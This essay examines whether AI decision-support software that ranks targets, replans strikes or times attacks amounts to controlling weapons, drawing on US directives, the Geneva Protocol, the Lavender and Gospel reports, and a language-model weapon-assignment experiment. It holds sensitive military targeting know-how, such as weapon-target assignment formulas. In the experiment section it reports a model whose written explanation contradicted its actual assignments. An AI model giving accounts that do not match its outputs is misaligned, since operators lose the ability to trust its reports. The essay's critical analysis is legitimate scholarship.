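Including decision-support software in the autonomous weapons talks would let diplomats use what they have already learned. For both kinds of system, they have to decide how far people may rely on a machine when applying the law and how to hold someone responsible afterwards. Joint talks would also suit systems such as the Patriot, which an operator can switch between advising and attacking. They would make it harder for a government to escape the rules by describing a weapon's targeting software as merely advisory. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the weapons talks with the wider discussion of military AI.

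But many measures designed for weapons make little sense for software that only gives advice. A limit on the area a drone may search has no obvious equivalent for a program that ranks 40 files. Decision support is also a much larger subject, because it is useful in every phase of targeting. Under the consensus rule, each new topic also gives a reluctant state something else to block.

A new process could focus on problems that the weapons talks have mostly neglected. Its members could work out how to record which recommendation led to which attack, how much time a reviewer needs, and what human rights law permits when software builds target lists from personal data. They could also choose a decision rule other than consensus. But a second process would take more money and staff, which would be especially hard on small foreign ministries that already struggle to staff the existing meetings.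 The two processes might also set conflicting rules for the point where planning software starts to send orders to weapons, or neither might cover it.

Taking no specific approach has advantages. The law of war already applies to every attack, whatever software helped to plan it, and general principles for military AI can cover new products without separate negotiations. Governments would also avoid tying rules to today's software. But each state would decide for itself, usually in secret, what counts as adequate human checking. This is roughly the present situation, and the fall in REAIM signatures gives little reason to expect common standards to emerge from it.

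Blanchard and Bruun think that the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of the three, so the choice will depend on what states are politically willing to do. But they recommend that states consider whether decision support needs its own process. The November conference strengthens that suggestion, because states that could not agree to "negotiate" about weapons are unlikely to accept a harder subject in the same forum.

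### Does planning software need a legal review?

An existing treaty duty might already apply to planning software. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Broadly, means are the weapons and equipment that forces fight with, and methods are the ways they use them.

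Each state carries out its own reviews and need not publish them. The United Kingdom, China and Russia are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Türkiye are not. Pentagon policy still requires lawyers to review weapons. At the September meeting, Türkiye insisted that the reviews in the Geneva report apply to each state only according to its existing obligations.

An autonomous weapon clearly needs a legal review. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC also argues that decision-support software is part of a means of warfare when it is integrated into a weapon platform. Separately, the ICRC argues that such software amounts to a method of warfare when it influences how forces use their weapons. States have not settled whether they agree with these arguments.

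The argument about integrated software is strong, because a review of a drone alone would leave out the program that chooses its targets. It is more doubtful that a stand-alone program is a method of warfare. Maps, weather forecasts and fuel schedules also influence how forces use weapons, but nobody expects a lawyer to review them under Article 36. A reviewer would also struggle to decide whether the law prohibits a ranking program, because the program attacks nobody and its effects depend on what the officer does with the ranking.

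Neither objection rules out a narrower duty to review software that labels objects as military or recommends attacking them. This duty would cover a program that identifies a vehicle as a launcher, but not a weather forecast. Lawyers already have to consider how forces expect to use a weapon, and they could do the same for this software. They could look at how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones and whether an officer can see the evidence behind a recommendation.

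The September report could widen the duty in another way. Sari points out that if software counts as a component of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute to an attack, a state may have to review it under Article 36 even though it is not itself a weapon. He thinks it is unclear whether the group wanted that result. A state that objected to this wider duty could rely on the chair's assurance that the new wording means the same as the old, and review only the components the weapon needs to work.

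Even if a state decides against a review, the law still requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If the software often mislabels vehicles and no lawyer or tester has found this beforehand, the officer has to catch the mistake during the operation, with whatever time and information the cell provides.

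## Does ranking targets amount to selecting them?

When software ranks targets, it orders a list and a person decides what to attack. Under the US and Red Cross definitions, the person selects the target. This is less clear when the list is too long for anyone to read in full, because people then examine only the top and the ranking partly determines which targets they choose.

### How staffs set priorities

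Priorities start from what the commander wants to achieve. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a high-value target as one the enemy commander needs in order to succeed. A high-payoff target is one whose loss would also contribute significantly to the friendly plan's success. A bridge may be vital to the enemy's supply line, but destroying it would be a mistake if friendly tanks have to cross it next week. Staff officers identify high-payoff targets by wargaming. They play their own plan against the enemy's likely moves and note which enemy losses would help most.

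Planners rank targets by importance in a high-payoff target list. The Department of the Army's *The Targeting Process* (2010), since replaced by a newer edition, includes sample formats for the list and two accompanying documents. The target selection standards set requirements such as how accurate and recent a sighting must be before a unit may treat an object as a target. The attack guidance matrix covers when and how to attack. A rocket launcher could therefore be first on the list, but a unit might still not be allowed to attack it because the only sighting is three hours old.

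A program could easily combine an object's importance, the age of the sighting and the ease of attack into a single score. An officer who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the object ranked high because it mattered or because it was easy to hit.

A target's importance has several parts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to consider its value, how long the enemy would take to feel its loss, how quickly the enemy could repair it and how much it produces. Analysts also consider its vulnerability, which depends partly on reserves, mobility and defences. An ammunition factory may be worth more than a depot, but troops at the front will feel the loss of the depot sooner. The 2023 edition of the Department of the Army's manual has an appendix on a tool for this kind of target value analysis.

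Scoring objects one at a time can also miss how they are connected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list can make the whole list ineffective. For example, destroying only two of a river's three bridges does little to stop the enemy crossing it.

This account of joint doctrine comes from the 2018 edition, which is probably out of date. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026. The new edition reportedly opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

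### Three jobs that people call ranking

A model that "ranks targets" may be doing any of three jobs. It may search sensor data and nominate objects that nobody has yet opened a file on. It may rank existing candidates before anyone has validated them, or it may rank approved targets.

If the software counts as part of a weapon system, the Department of Defense clearly lets a semi-autonomous weapon do the first and third jobs. Its list of permitted tasks does not mention ranking candidates, but a program that alerts an operator to several objects has to display them in some order. The better reading is that a semi-autonomous weapon may also rank candidates if an operator keeps control over the decision to select. The directive does not define what keeping control involves.

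All three jobs fall outside the ICRC's definition as long as a person then chooses the specific target. The classification changes under both definitions if armed drones attack directly from a list of candidate targets.

| Job | In the fictional strike cell | US directive, if the software is part of a weapon system and an officer chooses the targets | If drones attack straight from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
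| Nominating candidates | Proposing a 41st object | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous under both definitions |
| Ordering candidates | Sorting the 32 unapproved objects | Probably semi-autonomous | Autonomous under both definitions |
| Ordering approved targets | Sorting the 8 approved targets | Semi-autonomous | Still semi-autonomous under the US directive, and outside the ICRC's definition |

The order of the approved targets still matters, because the cell has 3 aircraft for 8 targets and may not attack a target near the bottom that day. But the joint force commander has accepted an attack on any of the 8, and the software only allocates aircraft among them. The list of candidates is a harder case, because nobody has checked the objects the software is sorting.

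### The case for calling it advice

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the simplest version of this argument when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions" because humans make them, according to CNN. US procedure supports him on paper, since a validation board or a commander can still reject the top-ranked candidate. If a target is something that somebody has decided to attack, the candidates on a ranked list are not yet targets.

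Staffs also had to rank targets long before they used AI. The Department of the Army observed in 2010 that the enemy frequently presents more targets than a force can deal with. Without software, the order in which people examine candidates may depend on when reports arrived, which analyst was on shift or which component commander pushed hardest. Analysts could not look at most of their data. A program that reliably puts real launchers near the top would help officers use their time better.

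This depends on the later approval being a real decision. Blanchard and Bruun point out that prioritisation software influences which potential targets its users see and focus on. They also warn that a person who relies on it too much may become a "passive approver".

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, add that the way software presents a recommendation can incline people to accept it, even when the decision is formally theirs alone. They worry more about software that recommends targets than about software that processes intelligence, because the first kind lets people hand over the moral and legal burden of deciding who might live or die. They acknowledge that both kinds can make the same mistakes, but a wrong label does more damage when it comes with a recommendation to attack.

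### Forty files and time for ten

On the evening before the strike cell's operation, the commander has not yet approved any of the 40 objects. The staff have five hours and need 30 minutes to examine each file properly, so they can examine 10. The software chooses which 10 by scoring every object from 0 to 10 for importance and for urgency (how soon the object is likely to move). Importance counts for 60 percent of the total and urgency for 40 percent.

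| Objects | Importance | Urgency | Total at 60/40 | Total at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 rocket launchers | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 suspected supply dumps | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 trucks | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 26 others | 5 or less | 5 or less | 5 or less | 5 or less |

The staff examine the 10 launchers and supply dumps, and nobody opens the other 30 files. The staff find too little evidence against 2 of the 10, and the commander approves the remaining 8.

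With equal weights, the four trucks would have taken the supply dumps' places. Even lowering the weight on importance from 58 to 57 percent puts the trucks ahead. No commander could give a military reason for preferring one figure to the other. The commander may not know the figure, because an administrator or the supplier may have set it months earlier. Blanchard and Bruun note that advisory systems, like autonomous weapons, can require people to make some targeting decisions during design and development.

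An officer could look up these weights and change them. A chatbot that ranks files on request, of the kind an unnamed US defence official described in March 2026, has no such settings. Its ranking can change if the officer rewords the request or supplies the files in a different sequence, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the ranking.

So the ranking influenced selection, because the commander could not have approved an attack on a truck whose file nobody had opened. One percentage point determined whether the people in four trucks or those at four supply dumps were at risk of attack the next day.

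But the ranking did not commit anyone to an attack. The staff rejected two of the objects ranked near the top, and a person approved each of the others. A low rank can only keep an object off the next day's target list. That may be a serious mistake if the object is a launcher that later fires on a town, but it is different from bombing the wrong truck.

The review limit also differs from the "cut line" on the prioritised target list, which falls among validated targets and reflects a shortage of aircraft and munitions. The strike cell's review limit comes earlier and depends on how much time the staff have, and nobody has checked the objects below it.

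With 40 files, the staff could largely solve the problem themselves. They could look at each file for two minutes, which would take 80 minutes, and still have 22 minutes instead of 30 to examine each of the 10 they judged most important. People would then be choosing the 10. With 4,000 files, a two-minute look at each would take more than 133 hours. How much a ranking determines selection therefore depends largely on how long the list is compared with the time people have.

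US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), or one every 86 seconds on average. The targets were not necessarily reviewed at that rate, since staff could have prepared many of them over months. The pressure on reviewers is likely to grow once a force has used up its prepared targets and depends on new nominations.

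### Gospel and Lavender

The best-documented case of software producing long target lists comes from Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Reports describe two systems, Gospel, which listed places, and Lavender, which listed people. Neither was a language model, as far as public accounts show.

Gospel proposes buildings, tunnels, bridges and other infrastructure as targets. Wood and colleagues, drawing on press reports, list its inputs as drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data and information on how people and groups move. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that during the 2021 Gaza war an AI system had produced 100 new targets a day, whereas staff had previously found about 50 a year. Press reports identified that system as Gospel.

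According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender scores individuals by combining signs such as calling and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. It then ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal attack. Lavender therefore performs both steps that come before approval, nominating candidates and ranking them.

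Most of what outsiders know about the use of the Lavender system comes from Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army had approved wide use of the lists after staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct.

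The number of names depended on where staff set the threshold. One officer said the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, and a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. This is the strike cell's problem on a much larger scale, because changing one setting added people to the list without any new evidence about them.

A list of this size discourages careful review. Reviewing 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours at half an hour each, or about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there, and checking that someone is a man would have caught few of those errors. These figures are illustrations, since no public record shows how many of the 37,000 people were reviewed or attacked.

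The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that its procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected civilian harm. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve an attack. Wood and colleagues note that it has also played down Gospel by comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet.

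Both accounts may be partly true. Nadibaidze suggests that Gospel and Lavender may have begun as databases for analysts but appear to have been used in practice to validate targets. A written requirement for an independent check also doesn't show how long the check took on a busy night.

Much remains unverified. The officers were anonymous, and no independent investigator has published the system's scores, thresholds or approval records. It is unclear how staff defined an error in their sample, how often reviewers rejected a name, or how often a second officer or a lawyer stopped an attack after the 20-second check. Reports also describe a separate tracking system, "Where's Daddy?", which has more to do with the timing of attacks than with the ranking.

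Even by the officers' account, however, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under the US or ICRC definition. The software applied no force, and a person approved each target, even if the check took only 20 seconds. Defenders can fairly say that the definitions draw the line where their drafters intended, at the use of force without a person's choice. Critics can reply that the definitions leave out how thoroughly each target is checked, which matters most to the people on the list, because they treat a 20-second check the same as a two-day investigation.

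### When ranking becomes selection in substance

Ranking targets amounts to selecting them when people examine only the top of the software's list and approve nearly all of it without checking the evidence themselves. If they examine only the top entries but do check the evidence, the ranking determines which candidates they overlook, but they still decide what to attack. If they go through the whole list but approve every entry unchecked, the order hardly matters, and the software in effect selects targets by putting them on the list.

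A high approval rate is not enough to show that this has happened, because careful reviewers would also approve almost everything a very accurate program recommended. The difference is whether reviewers had the time and evidence to find a reason to refuse. Nadibaidze argues that analysts and operators need time and space to consider a system's effects in the particular situation, which 20 seconds can hardly provide.

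The answer also depends on who chose the weights and how the ranking is checked later. If the commander chose the weights and understands their effects, the ranking applies the commander's own priorities, much as a staff officer would. If the supplier chose them and nobody in the cell knows what they are, no one in the chain of command is answerable for the judgement behind the ranking. A separate board that works from the original imagery can correct a poor ranking, at least for the objects that reach it, but a board that sees only the software's summary probably can't.

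US policy has no explicit test for whether ranking targets amounts to selecting them. The directive requires an operator to keep control over the decision to select, and an official could argue that anyone who can refuse has kept that control. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the House provision partly to lawmakers' worries about AI-generated target lists. The provision would bring ranking software within the rules without settling how much checking is enough.

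In the strike cell, the staff spent half an hour on each file and rejected two of the software's top ten targets based on the evidence. They selected the targets, though from a shortlist they had not chosen. If they had approved all ten in three minutes, the software would have selected the targets, even though the officer's name would still be on the orders.

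## Does changing a plan during a mission amount to controlling the weapon?

Software that ranks targets is used before anyone has approved an attack, whereas replanning changes the targets, weapons, routes or tasks in a plan that a commander has already approved. Plans rarely go unchanged through a day's flying, and staff officers and aircrews have always adjusted them. When software makes the adjustment, it may only be applying the commander's wishes to new circumstances, or it may be sending a weapon against something the commander never considered. Which of these is happening depends on what has changed and on whether a person sees the new plan before it takes effect.

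### What a replanning program calculates

Much of replanning comes down to deciding which weapon should go to which target. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, trace this "weapon–target assignment problem" back to a 1958 paper by A. S. Manne. In the textbook version, the planner looks for the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

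Σᵢ Vᵢ × ∏ⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The letter *i* stands for a target and *j* for a type of weapon. The sign Σ means "add up over all targets" and ∏ means "multiply over all weapon types". The other symbols are:

- Vᵢ, the value of destroying target *i*;
- pᵢⱼ, the probability that one weapon of type *j* destroys target *i*;
- xᵢⱼ, the number of weapons of type *j* that the planner sends against target *i*, which cannot add up to more than the force has.

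A target's chance of surviving one weapon is 1 − p. If each weapon hits or misses independently, multiplying these chances gives the target's chance of surviving every weapon sent against it. Multiplying that chance by V and adding up the results across all targets gives the total expected value of the surviving targets.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), specialists estimate the probabilities using models of weapon effects, then allow for enemy defences, weather and mechanical failure. These estimates may be wrong, but analysts can compare them with the results of earlier attacks. No test can establish a target's value in the same way. Whether a radar is worth 5 or 7 depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, so the values are the commander's judgments, even if a junior officer types them in.

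The formula has no term for civilians. A planner could add a fixed limit on expected civilian harm for each attack, which leaves the decision about how much harm is acceptable with the commander who set the limit. Alternatively, the planner could include civilian harm in the sum as a penalty. The program would then need a number for weighing civilian lives against military value, and whoever chose that number would have made part of the proportionality judgment in advance.

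### Two weapons and three targets

Suppose a force has one weapon of type A and one of type B, and a commander has approved three targets.

| Target | Value | Weapon A's chance of destroying it | Weapon B's chance of destroying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Supply dump | 6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Radar | 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The best plan sends A to the launcher and B to the supply dump. The expected value left standing is (10 × 0.2) + (6 × 0.3) + 5, or 8.8. Sending B to the radar instead would leave 9.5.

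The commander then learns that transport aircraft will cross the area tomorrow and raises the radar's value from 5 to 7. The old plan now leaves 10.8, while sending weapon B to the radar leaves 10.1, so the program moves B. Changing that one value redirects the attack from the people at the supply dump to the people at the radar, although nothing on the ground has changed and the probabilities are the same.

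A change in the facts can have the same effect. If the radar is still worth 5 but cloud cuts B's chance of destroying the supply dump to 0.5, the original plan leaves 10.0 and the alternative 9.5, so weapon B again goes to the radar. This time the program has applied the commander's existing priorities to new weather.

The order to weapon B is identical in both cases, so one cannot tell from the order who decided. If only the commander can change the values, a program that reassigns weapons is working out the consequences of the commander's priorities. If the program can raise the radar's value itself after reading an intelligence report, it has taken over a judgment that US doctrine gives to the commander, even though all three targets are approved.

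### A language model as the planner

Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center tested whether a language model could assign the weapons. They simulated air defence on a two-dimensional map. Ten attackers flew towards three protected sites without manoeuvring, and ten interceptors were already in the air.

At each decision point, a program sent a prompt to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt listed the distance and closing speed between every interceptor and every attacker, the time each attacker needed to reach its site, each attacker's threat level, each site's priority and the current assignment. It also included instructions to protect the high-priority sites and to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. The model had to return a row of ten numbers giving a target for each interceptor. A standard guidance method steered the interceptors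 between queries. If the model's output was malformed, the program queried the model again, and after repeated failures it switched to a conventional algorithm.

After 290 seconds of simulated time, the interceptors had stopped all ten attackers before any reached a protected zone. The model did not switch targets needlessly. Each query took one to two seconds, about the usual interval between updates in such systems.

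Autenrieb and Ostermann compared the language model with three conventional methods. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing, mixed-integer linear programming can also enforce rules such as a launcher's range, and in an auction the interceptors bid for targets without a central planner. These methods minimise a weighted sum of distance, speed, threat and mission relevance, which is simpler than the textbook formula. Autenrieb and Ostermann report that these methods performed about as well as the language model, but give no figures.

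The main advantage they claim for the model is therefore that nobody has to set the weights. This is convenient for an engineer but makes it harder to establish who decided what. The threat levels and site priorities were still inputs, but the model determined how much a site's priority should count against an interceptor's distance, and it could weigh the two differently at every query. With a weighted sum, a commander can look up that trade-off and change it.

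They also consider the model's decisions easier to interpret, and their paper includes a sample response with a short explanation. The explanation mentions reassigning two interceptors, but the row of numbers in the response is identical to the previous assignment in the sample prompt. The example may only be a mock-up, but in a real operation, an officer who read such an explanation and skipped the numbers would be wrong about where the interceptors were going.

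The program that checks the model's answers could also turn a mistake into a valid order, because it changes any target number outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. With ten interceptors and ten attackers, a further check that every attacker has an interceptor should catch most such errors. The fictional strike cell could not use that check because it has three aircraft for eight targets.

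The simulation also differs greatly from a strike cell in other respects. Its planner had the exact position of every object, everything on the map was hostile, and there were no civilians. All ten attackers had to be stopped, so the model decided where to send each interceptor but never whether to attack. Autenrieb and Ostermann call the work a proof of concept and plan to benchmark it properly and test evasive targets. Today's models are far more capable than gpt-4o-mini, so this one scenario is a poor guide to their performance.

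### Does an approval survive a change of plan?

The person who approves an attack has weighed the expected civilian harm from using certain weapons in a certain place against the military advantage. It makes sense to treat that approval as valid until a change to the plan alters the facts it was based on.

US doctrine broadly works this way, as far as outsiders can tell. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) contains the detailed procedures, but its distribution is restricted.

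Suppose the strike cell's three aircraft are armed drones and its planning software can send them new orders. Officials treat the software and drones as one weapon system. The officer approves a plan at noon, and the software then changes it.

| Change | Part of the scope of approval affected | Who must decide again under doctrine | US category if the system makes the change without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
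| New route | None, if the drone stays within the approved area | Normally nobody above the unit flying the mission | Semi-autonomous |
| Different weapon | Weapons, and possibly expected civilian harm | Nobody, if the approval covers the weapon; otherwise the officer, after a new collateral damage estimate | Semi-autonomous |
| Swap between approved targets | Neither target's approval, but one target may now escape attack | The officer, unless the noon approval allowed for swaps | Semi-autonomous |
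| New target of an approved type | The target, its location and expected civilian harm | The officer, after full checks | Autonomous |
| New target of a new type | The target and usually everything else | The officer, after full checks, or a higher commander | Autonomous |

**A new route** is usually harmless, and the commander's approval in the strike cell doesn't mention one. But the direction of an attack can matter. The U.S. Air Force lists axes of attack among the details that planners may neglect when they are short of time. A bomb that overshoots a supply dump might land in a field if it comes from the west, but hit a row of houses if it comes from the north. If the collateral damage estimate assumed an approach from the west, it is no longer reliable when a drone flies round a storm and attacks from the north.

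**A different weapon** may be necessary if cloud blocks a camera-guided bomb's view. The software might then send a drone with a heavier, satellite-guided bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a separate collateral damage estimate for each type of weapon that planners expect to use against a target. If the staff made an estimate for the heavier bomb and the commander permitted its use, the earlier approval still holds. Otherwise, someone has to estimate the harm and decide again.

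Under the US Department of Defense directive, a system's category depends on who selected the target, so the system would stay semi-autonomous even if it switched to a bomb four times as heavy. The directive addresses the danger of a heavier bomb separately, by counting excessive collateral damage as an "unintended engagement", which designers and testers must make less likely.

The change in the toy case is **a swap between approved targets**. The U.S. Air Force expects staff to have alternative targets ready in case one is no longer viable, and to identify which targets may go unattacked when they divert an aircraft. If the strike cell's officer approved attacks on all 8 targets as drones became available, the software can swap targets without a new decision. If the officer approved only three particular attacks, a drone that attacks a fourth target exceeds that approval. The attack would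 lack proper authority, but the system would probably still be semi-autonomous because the joint force commander had selected the fourth target.

A swap can also invalidate the approval of a strike it leaves in place. Suppose two of the approved dumps supply the same enemy brigade, and the commander accepted a risk to civilians near one of them because losing both would halt the brigade. If the software diverts the drone assigned to the other dump, the remaining attack achieves much less but endangers the same civilians. The textbook formula does not account for this because it adds the targets' values as if they were independent.

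**A new target of an approved type**, such as a newly found launcher of the same model as one on the list, has to go through the full checks, even though the commander plainly wanted such launchers destroyed. The directive does not let the approval extend to the new launcher, because a type of target is not a specific target group. The new launcher may be a decoy, or it may be beside a school when the approved one was in an empty field.

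Commanders can decide in advance. The U.S. Air Force allows an operations centre to pass engagement authority to aircrews, along with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon. A commander could set criteria for any launcher found in one valley, and a crew that applied them would make the final selection. If the drone's software applied them instead, the drone would be an autonomous weapon and would normally need senior review.

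The scattered tank formation that Noah Tan describes in Just Security is a borderline case. Drones that kept the tanks in sight would be attacking approved targets in new places, but drones that had to search for them might be selecting new targets. Tan thinks such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original approval, even inside a fixed area. The joint doctrine on lost targets partly supports this view, but it does not specify how much of the search a machine may do.

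**A new target of a new type** might be a command vehicle when the target list contains only launchers and supply dumps. Nobody has judged that such a vehicle is worth attacking, so the software has to assign it a value. The U.S. Air Force permits commanders to divert aircraft to an emerging target only if they give it a higher priority than the planned one, but here no commander has given the vehicle any priority. The directive puts this system in the same category as one that attacks an extra launcher, although this system has taken over much more of the commander's role.

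### Sending the plan to the officer or to the drone

The categories in the table apply when the new plan goes straight to the drone. If the officer must approve the plan before anything changes, all five changes are only proposals. A software suggestion to attack the command vehicle then serves the same function as a staff officer's recommendation, and the officer deciding on it can order the usual checks or reject it.

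Some new military tools appear to provide planning support rather than autonomous control. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one built on AI agents. An option is something a commander can accept or reject, but options that arrive within seconds may tempt a commander to decide just as quickly.

Suppose the software sends a new target to the screen of a pilot in a crewed aircraft without going through the officer, and the pilot attacks it. The aircraft is not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot chose to attack. But the pilot may not have had the authority to do so. The U.S. Air Force notes that crews may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft to attack a target that was not in the day's orders. Having any human between the software and the weapon therefore keeps the weapon from being defined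 as autonomous, but does not ensure that the chain of command authorized the attack.

A strike cell could also handle changes differently by type, for example by letting its software send new routes directly to the drones but requiring it to refer new targets to the officer. The program would then be a planning aid when it proposes targets and part of the weapon when it changes routes. Officials reviewing the system would need to know which changes the software can send without approval.

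The Pentagon may be considering a larger role for software. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarizes Western reporting on the revised US targeting doctrine. It says that humans initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine describes a possible move to AI initiating them under human control. Sputnik is a weak source on the US military, and its wording may be inaccurate. If the account is roughly right, the important question is whether "human control" would mean approving each new target or only being able to stop the system.

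### The case for letting software replan

One practical reason for commanders to let software change a plan without asking is speed. The U.S. Air Force warns that staff may have to finish targeting a fleeting object within minutes, and air defence crews can have only seconds. Software can recalculate the whole assignment whenever a target moves or an aircraft turns back.

The other is lost communications. As CSIS explains, most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut. A drone that cannot replan may then crash, drift off course, or carry on with a plan that has become dangerous, such as bombing a supply dump where a bus has just stopped. The duty of precaution can require attackers to cancel such an attack, so the ability to abandon a target is a safeguard.

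Losing a link does not justify every kind of replanning. Tan describes early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that could keep pursuing a target its operator had already selected when the data link failed. By contrast, Russia's V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator where jamming blocks radio control. Both weapons can operate without a link, but only the V2U replaces the operator's choice of target. Wood and colleagues similarly distinguish weapons that have lost contact with their operators from those that are autonomous throughout an engagement.

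Fixed limits on the software's choices are a reasonable compromise. The strike cell's officer could let the software choose among the 8 approved targets, but only within each target's area and time window, and only with permitted weapons for which the staff have estimated the civilian harm. The drones could remove targets from the list but not add any. If a drone lost track of a moving target, it could not attack that target until a person had identified it again.

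Even within these bounds, the software can send three drones to three different targets out of eight in 336 ways, before counting routes and weapons. The officer does not have to examine all 336 if each attack is acceptable by itself and none depends on another. If attacks do depend on each other, as with the two supply dumps that feed one brigade, the officer would need to add a rule that the software attacks both or neither.

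### Small changes can produce a new plan

The main objection to fixed bounds is that a series of permitted changes can lead to a plan that nobody approved. Suppose the strike cell's approvals allow up to two expected civilian casualties per target. The noon plan sends two drones against launchers in open country, with no expected casualties, and one against a supply dump near a village, with one expected casualty.

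During the afternoon, a launcher drives into a wood, so the software sends the first drone to a second supply dump, with an estimated two casualties. The second drone runs low on fuel and switches from its launcher to a nearer dump, with an estimated one casualty. Cloud then forces the third drone to use a heavier bomb that the commander had permitted, which raises its estimated casualties from one to two.

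Each change is within the bounds, but together they result in three attacks on supply dumps and none on launchers, and they raise the expected number of civilian casualties from one to five. The officer might have preferred to keep a drone back in case a launcher reappeared. The textbook formula would never lead to that choice, because it assigns no value to saving a weapon, and any attack with some chance of destroying a target of positive value reduces the sum it minimizes.

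Human staffs can drift in the same way. The U.S. Air Force warns that people absorbed in the daily routine may lose sight of the commander's objectives, until execution becomes "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". Software could make this worse, because it can revise a plan dozens of times using values the commander set that morning. A human planner might notice that the operation no longer makes sense and call the commander.

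This drift does not make the strike cell's drones autonomous weapons under the US definition, because a person selected every target. However, the officer has lost control over the operation as a whole. A stricter definition of an autonomous weapon would do little to restore that control, but better bounds could help. The officer could cap the expected civilian harm for the whole day, reserve one drone for launchers, or require a new approval once the software has changed two of the three attacks.

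These limits would have kept the afternoon's plan from going as far as it did. But when communications fail, a drone that needs a new approval must abandon its attack because it cannot reach the officer. Commanders who want software to replan under jamming will be tempted to set loose limits, even though jamming is when they are least able to see what the software is doing.

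## Does choosing the moment to strike amount to controlling the weapon?

A planning program can change the hour of an attack while leaving every target, weapon and route as the officer approved them. Under the US directive, a weapon is not autonomous merely because software chooses when to fire at a target that a person has selected. But the number of civilians nearby often depends on the hour, so rescheduling an attack can invalidate the judgment behind a commander's approval.

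### Recommending, scheduling and releasing

People use "timing" for three different jobs. In the simplest, software recommends a time to a planner. The fictional strike cell's program might compare the weather, the enemy's routine and the aircraft's fuel, then suggest bombing a depot at 05:00. The strike doesn't happen until the officer orders it, so the program is a decision support system.

Software can also set the order and spacing of attacks that a commander has already approved. It might send one drone against a radar ten minutes before the others arrive, so that the radar cannot help shoot them down. If an officer signs the schedule, the software has again only made a recommendation. If the software sends the times straight to the drones, it is acting as part of a weapon system. That system is semi-autonomous, because a person selected every target.

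In the third job, a person chooses the target and sets a condition, and the weapon fires when its sensors detect that the condition is met. A drone might circle above an approved launcher and fire once the launcher has left a village. Ordinary bombing involves a mild version of this. The Israel Defense Forces said in a reply published by the Guardian that computers on their aircraft calculate the release point for unguided bombs. These computers adjust the release by only a moment, while the drone could fire at any time in an afternoon.

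The drone can still be semi-autonomous, because a person chose that launcher before the software began to wait. The condition determines only the time of the attack. If the order were to fire at *any* launcher that left the village, the condition would also determine which launcher to attack, and the drone would be an autonomous weapon. The Red Cross definition leads to the same classification in each case, even though it mentions uncertainty about the time of a strike as a feature of autonomous weapons.

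The Department of Defense also requires a weapon's controls to show clearly what the operator must do and what the system will do. An operator who arms the drone should therefore know that it will choose when to fire. But within the approved period, nobody has to look at the target again before the drone fires.

### What the law ties to the hour

The law of war depends more on timing than the directive's categories do. Under Article 52 of the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The expected harm to civilians also changes during the day. Proportionality compares that harm with the military advantage, so an assessment that was sound at dawn may be wrong a few hours later.

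Article 57 sets out the duty of precaution. Attackers must verify the target and choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive.

Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, includes the timing of an attack among the methods that attackers must choose with care. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in German-occupied countries on days and at times when the workers were away. They did this mainly to spare their compatriots and took no such care elsewhere, but the rule now requires the same conduct. In Iraq in 2003, US forces tried where possible to bomb cities at night, when people had left the streets.

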